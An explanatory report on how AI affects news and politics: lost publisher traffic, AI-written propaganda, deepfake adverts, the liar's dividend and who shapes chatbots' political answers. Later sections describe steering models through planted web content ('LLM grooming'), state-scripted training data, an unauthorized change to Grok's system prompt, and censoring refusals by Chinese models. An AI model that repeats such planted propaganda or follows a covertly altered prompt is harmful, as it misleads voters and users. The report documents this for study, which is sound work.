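A news site earns money from its visitors through adverts and subscriptions. Someone who reads a summary of an article may have no reason to open the article, even if the summary links to it. If they don't, the publisher earns nothing from them, though it paid for the reporting.

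The *Financial Times* has reported a 25–30% fall in readers arriving through search, according to the EBU. This is one newspaper's figure, and it doesn't show how much of the fall is due to AI. It would also reflect any changes in how search engines rank pages or in how much people want to read the news.

The damage also depends on the share of a site's visits that come from search. A 30% fall in search visits reduces total visits by 12% at a site that gets 40% of its visits from search, but by only 3% at a site that gets 10%. Anyone forecasting the effect on the whole industry has to guess how this share varies between publishers, whether the decline will continue, and whether AI companies will pay for the articles they use.

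The most worrying forecast is that chatbots will give worse answers about minor races if lost website visits force small newsrooms to close, because the chatbots will have less local reporting to draw on. Voters already turn to chatbots for these races because coverage is thin, and these are also the races where they have the fewest other ways to check the answers.

Publishers also risk being blamed for mistakes they didn't make. In BBC research, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. People may react differently when they encounter such an error, if they notice it at all.

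### Is AI the reason people distrust the news?

Trust in news has fallen to 37% across the Reuters Institute's 48 markets, the lowest level since the institute began measuring it in 2015. It fell in 29 of the markets, most sharply in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*. Chatbot use for news also rose over the past year, though the two trends may be unrelated.

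Chatbots are unlikely to have had a large direct effect on overall trust, because only 10% of people get news from them each week. To lower overall trust by one point through those people alone, chatbots would have to lower trust among them by ten points. Chatbots are also available in most countries, so they don't readily explain why trust fell so much in Ireland and Peru but did not fall at all in 19 other markets. In the British experiment, trust changed in much the same way whether people researched political topics with a chatbot or a search engine, though the experiment covered only one short session.

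AI summaries reach more people than chatbots do and could have a larger effect on trust in the news. To measure that effect, researchers could randomly hide the summaries from some users for several months and then ask all participants how much they trust the news. AI might also reduce trust among people who use neither summaries nor chatbots, if enough fake images and articles circulate to make them doubt real ones.

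## Do AI-made propaganda and fake media deceive people or make them doubt real evidence?

Generative AI could help propagandists by making propaganda cheaper to produce or by making each piece more persuasive. It could also convince people that anything can be faked, so that they stop believing genuine recordings. These claims need separate evidence. Doubling the output of a propaganda site achieves little if nobody visits it, and people can come to distrust real videos even if no fake has ever fooled them.

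### A propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly looked like an American news site, but its journalists were invented and it belonged to a Russian influence operation, a covert campaign to sway opinion. Until September 2023, it copied most of its articles word for word from the hyperpartisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. Its operators then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. They sometimes published the model's notes by mistake, including a note that the article favoured Republicans and Trump, as instructed.

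Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, analysed the 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. After the switch, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as before. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so the researchers avoided exaggerating the increase by using the busier period before the drop as their baseline.

They also conclude that the site covered a wider range of topics. It drew on more varied sources, but their main measure of breadth is less convincing. For each article, they estimated the share *p* devoted to each of 28 topics and calculated its entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is zero for an article on a single topic and higher for one that mixes several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, so individual articles mixed more topics, but a site could score high by publishing the same mixture every day.

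To test persuasiveness, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from a pool of ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Both sets increased agreement with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible either way.

The AI therefore roughly matched the human partisans whose work the site had been copying. Copying was already almost free, so AI could save the operators little on writing, but it let them translate Russian stories and slant mainstream ones as they wanted. Wack and colleagues could not observe the site's costs, and they acknowledge that something else, such as extra staff, might have changed at the same time.

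Most of the rewritten articles were also just filler. The operation's main aim was apparently to plant invented stories, such as one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated that story on social media. A busy site makes such a story look more credible, but the study does not show how much the extra articles helped it spread.

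The savings are probably larger for operations that used to pay writers. At its height around the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people to produce almost 1,000 posts, comments and other items a week, according to Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. The researchers sent 13 models 2,200 requests for British election disinformation, such as false local voting dates and invented accusations against MPs, and most of the models broadly complied. In experiments with 2,340 people, most models released since 2022 produced text that people failed to identify as AI-written more than half the time. This is good evidence that AI can replace much of the writing, though text that passes as human may not persuade anyone.

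### Why many reworded copies might work better than one

Influence operations often post the same message from many accounts. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, explain why this might work. People find a claim easier to take in when they have seen it before, and they tend to mistake that ease for a sign that the claim is true (the illusory truth effect) or widely believed. But identical posts look like the work of one author, and readers who notice may resist the message. An LLM can avoid identical posts by rewording the message for each account.

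Suppose a reader sees ten complaints about a wind farm, and each independent complaint multiplies her estimate of the odds that the town opposes it by 1.2. If all ten seem independent, they multiply her estimate by 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2, but if she realises that they are copies of one complaint, they multiply it by only 1.2.

To test this, the researchers took posts from two real campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 US election was stolen and the other that powerful people were exploiting COVID-19 for profit and power. They had ChatGPT paraphrase the posts, which made the vocabulary 44% more varied and changed the meaning only slightly. They then showed 1,200 people reworded posts, identical posts or unrelated ones.

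| Outcome | Reworded posts vs unrelated | Identical posts vs unrelated | Reworded vs identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the exact claim (six-point scale) | +0.13 (−0.02 to 0.29) | +0.01 (−0.15 to 0.16) | +0.11 (−0.02 to 0.24) |
| Perceived public agreement with the campaign's broad story | +1.73 (0.25 to 3.21) | +1.20 (−0.28 to 2.68) | +0.53 (−0.96 to 2.02) |
| Willingness to share | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.06) | −0.19 (−0.30 to −0.08) | +0.08 (−0.01 to 0.18) |

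Reworded posts made people think more of the public agreed, and identical posts made people less willing to share. Neither kind clearly changed what people believed. None of the differences in the last column is clear either, so the experiment doesn't establish that rewording works better than copying. The participants mostly disbelieved the claims from the start, and repetition works best on claims people are unsure about. Repetition might therefore help a new rumour about a local wind farm more than a famous story about a stolen election.

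Rewording also makes a campaign harder for platforms to catch, because a search for duplicate posts misses reworded ones. The AI-text detectors that Dash and colleagues tried mostly failed to flag the reworded posts as AI-written.

### What real operations have achieved

OpenAI bans accounts that use ChatGPT for covert influence operations and publishes reports on what they did. The table shows five cases from 2025 and 2026.

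| Operation | What the operators used AI for | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian accounts posing as Latinos (2025) | Tweets | 150–350 views for a typical tweet, with no likes or shares |
| Chinese accounts posing as ordinary Americans (June 2026) | Comments, cartoons and edited images | Little or no engagement on most posts |
| Russian-promoted "expert community" (August 2026) | Posts promoting its website | Few views for typical posts, but Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers each |
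| Iranian network of invented journalists (October 2026) | Polishing articles, pitching them to editors, social media comments | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| Russian campaign in Latin America (October 2026) | Mostly reports to superiors, plus some forged documents and audio scripts | Official denials, fact-checks and a response from a politician |

The Iranian network with the invented journalists is the clearest evidence that AI can help propaganda reach real publications. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, calls it "Bogus Bylines". The operators created seven fake authors and used ChatGPT to polish long articles, mostly about the US-Iran war. The UK-based Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of them, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*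 (2026). Another posted on the American site Daily Kos, but in a section where anyone can post without an editor's approval.

The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026 (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). One freelancer could write that many, since it is only about six a month, so AI probably helped mainly by improving the English. Darren Linvill, an influence-operations researcher who worked on the DC Weekly study, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled to do this a few years ago.

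The same operators also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies. Outlets did publish the articles that the operators pitched one at a time. One of these outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, but nobody knows how many people read the articles or changed their minds because of them.

AI played a smaller part in the Russian campaign in Latin America, where the operators used ChatGPT mainly to report to their superiors. They sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. They said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported on one such event. After a Polish outlet covered it too, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament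 suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. The operators also set up a fake research centre, which recruited local people who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the "International Burke Institute" claimed famous academics as its experts and published an index of countries' sovereignty that favored Russia. Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked, 34 were copied from elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT to advertise the institute, while the website's content came from other sources.

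These reports cover only operations that OpenAI caught using its models, so an operation running an open model on its own computers would not appear in them. OpenAI also has a stake in some of the issues the operations posted about. The Chinese accounts criticised American data centres, and a connected network spread false claims about leaks of ChatGPT users' data. The posts and view counts are still useful evidence, but OpenAI's judgement of the operations' importance deserves more caution.

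### Swarms of AI personas

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that networks of AI agents could control many social media accounts. Older bots mostly repeat prepared messages, but each account in these swarms would keep a consistent identity, remember past conversations and reply to real people. The accounts would coordinate with one another and learn which messages work, with little human supervision. A few people could then make thousands of accounts look like a grassroots movement.

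The operators of the Chinese accounts attempted or planned parts of what the swarm forecast describes. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), they posed as students, mothers, clerks and investors, and asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage activity across platforms. They also uploaded an internal report with plans for believable long-term accounts that would interact with one another and test different topics. But they were still asking a chatbot for comments and pictures, and their posts attracted almost no attention.

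This doesn't rule out swarms elsewhere, because a successful one would look like a crowd of ordinary users. The University of Zurich's accounts posted on r/changemyview for months without users knowing they were AI. That test shows AI personas can blend into a real community, but not that thousands of them can coordinate without supervision or change public opinion.

### AI adverts in the 2026 midterms

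Unlike a fake account with no followers, an American political campaign can buy an audience. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted adverts made or altered with AI during the 2026 midterms. It published its first count in May, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, and its September count in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Greenwood (2026) reports the project's October figures in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*.

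| Count | Adverts found | Spending on them | Share with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | 48% |
| September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% |
| October | 220 | At least $137 million | Under 30% |

The October disclaimer figure comes from *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported a total of $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. The multiple is so large because the 2024 figure was at most about $62,000.

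Republican candidates and groups sponsored 80% of the adverts in the September count and 90% of those in Deck's total. Democrats sponsored 11% of the September adverts.

The Wesleyan Media Project calls its totals an undercount. Its researchers look for news reports, disclaimers and artificial-looking pictures, so they can miss an advert that uses AI subtly. Adverts without a disclaimer are harder to find, so the real share without one is probably higher than the table shows. Some of the growth may come from researchers and journalists getting better at spotting AI.

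The spending figures are estimates of what sponsors paid to show the adverts, and they exclude production costs. Airtime costs the same whether or not a video was made with AI, so the figures show that campaigns were willing to spend heavily on showing AI adverts, but not how much money AI saved them.

Some AI adverts can make their point without deceiving viewers. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that in January Ken Paxton, a Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, shared a video of his rival John Cornyn dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett. Viewers can get the message that the two are too close without believing the dance happened. Other adverts use deepfakes, which are AI-made recordings in which a real person appears to do or say something they did not. The group Citizens for Sanity released several adverts with a lifelike James Talarico, the Democratic candidate. In one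 described by PolitiFact, he appears to say that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist". A viewer who thinks the video is real has been deceived about what he said.

As of early December, no study appears to have measured whether these adverts changed votes. The small effects of conventional adverts are a rough guide to what to expect. To test whether AI changes this, researchers could randomly assign voters to see an AI-made attack, the same attack made without AI, or an unrelated advert. They could then ask voters both how they would vote and what the candidate really said, because a deepfake might mislead people about a candidate's statements without changing their vote.

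### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes can also help politicians who have been recorded doing something embarrassing. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend, meaning the benefit a person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. It works in four steps:

1. A genuine recording of a politician taking a bribe becomes public.
2. The politician says that AI made it.
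3. Voters know that AI can make such recordings, so some of them think the denial might be true.
4. The politician loses less support than they would have lost without the denial.

How much it helps a politician to falsely call a real video fake depends on how common voters think fakes are and how often they think guilty politicians lie. As an invented example, suppose a voter assumes that politicians deny all fake videos and 30% of real ones. If she thinks that 2% of damaging videos are fake, the chance that a denied video is fake is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.98 × 0.3) ≈ 6%. If she thinks that 20% are fake, it is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.80 × 0.3) ≈ 45%.

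News about deepfakes can therefore make a politician's denial far more useful, even if voters never see a deepfake. But politicians' lies can also eliminate this benefit. If voters expect every guilty politician to claim that the video is fake, they learn nothing from the claim, and the 45% falls back to 20%.

The best-known experimental evidence comes from *The Liar's Dividend*, by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024). In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults saw reports of real political scandals, along with invented responses from the politicians. Some responses said it is hard to know what is true these days, while others accused opponents of spreading falsehoods to rally supporters. When participants read about the scandal, both kinds of response raised support for the politician and worked better than an apology or silence. These responses were largely ineffective when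 participants saw a video of the scandal.

That difference makes sense because readers of a written report have to trust the journalist, while a video seems to let people judge for themselves. But the experiments took place before the lifelike AI videos of the 2026 campaign. If voters now think video is as easy to fake as text, denying a video may work better than it did in the experiments.

The false denials did not lower participants' general trust in the media. A politician can therefore benefit from the liar's dividend without making people more distrustful overall, at least after a single exposure. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Nate Persily of Stanford Law School believes AI is worsening Americans' loss of faith in institutions to tell them what is true. He may be right, but trust was already falling before AI adverts became common.

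### Can warnings make people doubt true content?

Warning people about fake media could protect them, but it could also make them doubt real media. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two survey experiments in which warnings made people more likely to think that real political videos were fake, and no better at telling real videos from fake ones.

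Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) found a similar drawback in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*. Their three experiments, with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage about misinformation. These measures reduced belief in false claims but could also reduce belief in true ones.

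Whether such a warning does more good than harm depends partly on how much of what people see is false. Suppose a person reads 100 claims, of which 95 are true and five are false, and a warning lowers her chance of believing any claim by 4 percentage points. On average, she will reject 0.2 more false claims and 3.8 more true ones. The warning could still be worthwhile if believing the false claims, such as a fake voting date, does far more harm than rejecting true ones. But advice that helps people recognise reliable sources would lead them to reject far fewer true claims.

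### Is distribution the real limit?

Simon, Altay and Mercier argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown. The internet already holds far more false content than anyone reads, so adding more need not increase how much people consume. Most people mainly follow established news sources, and those who seek out misinformation often do so because it suits their views. Better writing may matter little to readers who would have accepted a crude version. The researchers also doubt that personalisation makes much difference, and later persuasion experiments have largely supported that view.

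Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, similarly argued in a 2024 KQED story that AI helps operators produce more content and translate it better, but doesn't solve their main problem, which is getting the content in front of people in a credible way.

The later disclosures mostly support this. Extra tweets and comments from unknown accounts reached almost nobody, and the operations that got attention used newspapers, schools or institutions that people already trusted. OpenAI found that the October campaigns aimed at established media seemed to reach more people than those relying on fake social media accounts. The low reply rates to AI text messages from campaigns also show how hard it is to hold people's attention.

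However, the Iranian articles weaken the claim that production and distribution are separate problems. Fluent writing helped the fake journalists get past editors, who control access to their readers. AI could give more operators access to small publications that cannot check every contributor. Operators may also be able to reach chatbot users by planting content for the chatbots to find.

The argument is also much weaker for politicians and parties that already have an audience. Paxton could show his video to his followers, and groups with large advertising budgets could put AI-made adverts on television. The liar's dividend doesn't depend on distributing a fake either, because a politician who wants to deny a genuine recording already has reporters waiting for a comment.

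## Who controls the political content of AI answers?

A campaign or government that influences a chatbot's answers can reach people who would never visit its own website. At least five things shape what a chatbot says about politics, and different people control them.

| Point of control | Who controls it | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone who publishes large amounts of free text, and the developer who selects it | Government-scripted news in Chinese-language training data |
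| Post-training | The developer | DeepSeek's pro-government answers about China |
| System prompt | The company that runs the chatbot | Grok's remarks about "white genocide" |
| Retrieved sources | Website owners, and the developer who ranks or blocks their sites | A Missouri candidate whose website edits apparently won a chatbot's recommendation |
| Refusals | The developer, sometimes on a government's orders | Chinese models declining questions about dissidents |

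Retrieved sources, the web pages a chatbot looks up while answering, matter most for recent events, which its training text doesn't cover. Readers can rarely tell from an answer which point of control produced it. For example, *DeepSeek for healthcare* identifies post-training as only the likely cause of the Chinese model's pro-government slant, because the company had not described that part of its training.

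### Grok and "white genocide"

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then discussed attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). When users pointed out that this was off-topic, Grok apologised and returned to the subject.

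xAI's explanation was that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). xAI restored the old prompt, promised to publish its prompts from then on, and announced a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

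A *New York Times* reporter documented the behaviour on the day it began, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). It was easy to spot because the remarks were unrelated to the questions and users could compare Grok's public replies on X. One reply to a user also included the claim that Grok's creators had instructed it to address the topic, but this is weak evidence by itself because a model can generate false accounts of its own instructions.

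The cause of an earlier change was much harder to establish. Grok had been naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X. In February 2025, xAI admitted that a change to the prompt had stopped Grok from naming them, and blamed a former OpenAI employee. But The Decoder reports that Grok's answers were still softer in April, although xAI said the prompt had not changed since. The company may have altered the model's weights, which publishing the prompt would not reveal. An outsider could detect such a change only by asking the same questions regularly and keeping the answers, and even then couldn't tell deliberate steering from a side effect of an ordinary update.

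Steering can also have unintended effects. A day after the South Africa episode began, Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that an instruction to distrust "mainstream narratives" about South Africa may also have affected answers about the Holocaust, though xAI did not confirm this.

### Censorship in Chinese models

Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before releasing a chatbot to the public. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models had refusal rates of 60% (BaiChuan), 36% (DeepSeek), 32% (Ernie Bot) and 10% (ChatGLM). None of the other five had a rate above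 3%. Some Chinese answers were also false. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

Besides the rules, training on text that censors have already cleaned may also explain how Chinese models answer. But if the training text were the only cause, the language of the question should matter more than the origin of the model, and Pan and Xu found the reverse. The gap between Chinese and other models also shrank on less sensitive topics. The Chinese model that refused least was a version of ChatGLM released before the rules took effect, though one model can't establish a trend.

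In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a more precise method, writing requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changing only the names of the cities and the government. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse requests about Beijing than requests about Washington or an invented town. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than help with expressing an opinion, even for rallies supporting the government. This matches earlier research, which found that Chinese censors often tolerate criticism but suppress anything that could bring crowds together.

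The same researchers' comparison between Chinese and American models was inconclusive. The Chinese models' excess refusal rate over the American models was 18.4 percentage points higher for political requests than for other harmful requests. But about 17 of the 70 possible ways to label four of the eight models "Chinese" would have produced a difference at least that large. A comparison within one model avoids this problem because the model serves as its own control.

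Users outside China may encounter less of this slant, depending on the model. NIST, the US government's standards institute, found that Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. Companies can also build new models from Chinese ones. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the company CTGT trained a model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and found that it did not inherit the censorship. When asked about Uyghur detention camps, DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of them, while the new model described "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested only one pair of models.

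### State media in the training data

A government can also influence models it doesn't regulate by spreading its own text across the web. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched an open collection of Chinese-language training text for passages that matched news articles scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, only 1.64% of the collection but 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain leaders and political institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of them.

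To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an open model whose original training data included little Chinese, on one of three sets of documents: government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. The other documents had weaker effects. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model described China as a democracy, while the version trained on random pages still described it as an autocracy.

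This shows that scripted news can shift a model's answers, but not how much it has shifted those of commercial models. Articles concentrated at the end of training may have more influence than the same articles scattered among trillions of words. The evidence from commercial models is less direct. Human judges compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and found the Chinese version more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. But this could simply be because ordinary Chinese writers are more positive about their country. To check whether media control matters more generally, Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. The less free a country's press was, the more models tended to favour its government when answering in its language rather than in English. Messing, one of the researchers, repeated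 the tests on newer models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and this pro-government lean.

Independent publishers may be making the problem worse by blocking the programs that collect text for AI companies. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found that the share of state-media pages in English web data that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The main change was the loss of independent public broadcasters, which fell from about 0.22% of all pages to 0.01%. Controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%, and state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19%. State media makes up a much larger share of pages in languages with little text online. It supplies 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, and more than half of those come from controlled outlets.

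### Websites written for chatbots

Some propagandists appear to write for AI systems. The Pravda network, a group of at least 150 websites, republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that the model's developers removed the network from their training data. Few people seem to read the sites, so researchers suspect that the operators want chatbots to be trained on the articles or to retrieve them, a tactic known as "LLM grooming".

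Audit results vary widely on how often this works. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network and found that the chatbots repeated the claims in a third of their answers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found far less repetition and attributed it to "data voids", topics that reliable sources have barely covered. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reports on an audit by the British think tank Demos, which used claims from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. For Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), testers deliberately looked for data voids.

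| Audit | What the testers asked about | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked claims, four chatbots | 5% |
| Demos | Claims from one sanctioned organisation, five models | About 17% |
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread, ten chatbots | 34% |
| Global Disinformation Index | Contested topics with little mainstream coverage, two models | About 70% |

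Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of questions. A chatbot that searches for a rumour about a Ukrainian village may find only the site that invented it, whereas a search about the invasion brings up thousands of reliable articles. The definitions differ too. Demos separately counted another 31% of answers that used the organisation's claims without saying where they came from.

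In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) criticise earlier audits for relying on a few questions and manual grading. Their automated audit found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than those audits suggested, especially in answers to general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did present the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

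The high and low figures can both be right. Suppose one question in 200 about the war falls into a data void, and chatbots repeat a false claim in 70% of those cases. Only 0.35% of all answers about the war would then contain a false claim because of a void. The danger is greater if propagandists can also get people to ask those questions, for example by spreading a rumour on social media that users then check with a chatbot.

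### Campaigning for a chatbot's recommendation

American campaigns use similar methods openly, under the name "answer engine optimisation". Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic primary candidate for Missouri's legislature, used CampSight, a progressive group's tool for tracking what chatbots tell voters. The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) reports that a chatbot first recommended Lloyd's opponent, citing her focus on small businesses. After Lloyd added questions and answers about himself to his website, the chatbot recommended him.

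A single before-and-after comparison proves little, because chatbots can answer the same question differently each time. A proper test would repeat the question a hundred times before and after a candidate edited their site, and do the same for a candidate who had changed nothing. But such an edit could plausibly change a chatbot's answers in a minor race, where the candidate's own site may be most of what the chatbot can find. Caucus AI, a company that monitors such answers, found that new text on Wikipedia appeared in a chatbot's answer in about 12 minutes.

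More ambitious plans involve other people's websites. The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters* describes consultants' proposal to the campaign of Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. They suggested creating hundreds of policy pages and citations, buying placements on sites that chatbots already cite, and posting on Reddit, then adjusting the content until the chatbots' answers reflected Minogue's platform. The campaign did not respond to questions about the proposal. When a chatbot summarizes a paid article from a news site, it may leave out any label showing that the article was paid for.

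Nobody has shown how much control this gives candidates. Jordan Haines, who leads the CampSight team, told Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control", but Haines's organisation offers the tool. Beth Simone Noveck, who studies AI and democracy at Northeastern University, told *The New York Times*, which first published the article about Lloyd, that the models change too unpredictably for anyone to control the process easily. Developers could also stop their models from recommending any candidates. Brazil's electoral court ordered them to do so, but ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini still ranked candidates weeks later, according to an AFP report carried by Black Belt News Network.

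### How to measure political slant

Researchers measure slant in three main ways. They give a model a political questionnaire, ask people to rate its answers, or send it paired prompts that differ only in which political side they take, such as a request for an essay supporting gun control and a request for one opposing it.

Different methods of measuring political lean can give different results for the same model. Suppose a chatbot declines to say what it thinks of gun control and writes equally good essays for both sides, but answers the open question "What should I know about gun control?" with four arguments for stricter laws and two against. It would look neutral on a questionnaire and on paired prompts, but readers of its ordinary answers would notice a lean.

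Questionnaire results also depend on how the questions are asked. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues showed that models give different answers when forced to pick an option than when they can reply freely, and that small changes in wording also matter. Researchers can avoid this problem by having people rate models' ordinary answers. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had 10,007 Americans judge answers from 24 models. Both Democrats and Republicans saw a left-wing slant in nearly all the models. But ratings measure perception, and readers may see an accurate answer as slanted if the facts favour one party's position.

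Developers' own tests find less slant. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts, in which five of six models treated both sides even-handedly in 89–97% of pairs and the sixth, Meta's Llama 4, did so in 66%. The main grader was one of Anthropic's own models. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias, but most replies have nothing to do with politics. If one in a hundred did, up to 1% of political replies would show signs of bias.

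Any measurement can also go out of date. Researchers put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily during the 2024 campaign, and found that the traits the models associated with each candidate shifted over time (Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*). Newer audits suggest that a single score per model may miss much of the slant. Before the 2026 midterms, ChatGPT's answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party when its memory was on, so a model could be balanced on average and still slant its answers towards each user's party.

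### Is there a neutral answer?

The case for neutrality is that a few chatbots answer hundreds of millions of people, many of whom assume the answers are impartial. A newspaper with a known slant, by contrast, has competitors, and its readers can allow for its views.

Developers and governments define neutrality differently. OpenAI tests for five faults: presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, amplifying a user's slant, dismissing a user's viewpoint, and refusing political questions without good reason. Anthropic tests whether a model treats opposing requests equally. A July 2025 order by President Trump requires models bought by the US government to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma they must not favour. Critics can argue that singling out one side's ideas is itself partisan. China requires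 models to uphold the state's values, not to be neutral.

Abiri and Towfigh (2026), in *Epistemic Subordination*, argue that no model starts from a neutral position, because its training text comes mostly from English-speaking, Western and well-educated people, whose assumptions become the default. Post-training, they say, changes only what the model says. They point to Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers after Google had instructed it to show diverse people. Their point about defaults is persuasive, but their claim that the default is irreversible is hard to reconcile with how far a few thousand news articles moved Llama 2.

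Some slants are more acceptable than others, even though no standpoint is neutral. People who disagree about abortion can agree that a chatbot should help both sides draft a letter to a senator, and researchers can use paired prompts to test whether it does. But equal treatment is a poor guide to factual questions. A chatbot that gave equal space to claims that vaccines cause autism and claims that they don't would mislead its users.

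### Does hidden slant change people's minds?

A chatbot's slant can influence people even when they haven't asked for an argument. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher, Feng and colleagues had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss obscure political topics and divide a city budget with the help of a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. Participants moved towards the chatbot's side, even when it opposed their own party. Few would have had firm opinions on such topics, so the effect on well-known issues may be smaller.

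Writing assistants can have a similar effect by suggesting how to finish a sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others used an assistant whose suggestions favoured one answer. The assistant changed what people wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

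Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended this finding to other social issues in two experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Most participants did not notice that the AI's suggestions were slanted. Suggestions that appeared as people wrote influenced them more than reading similar text did, so exposure to the arguments can't be the full explanation. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce its effect.

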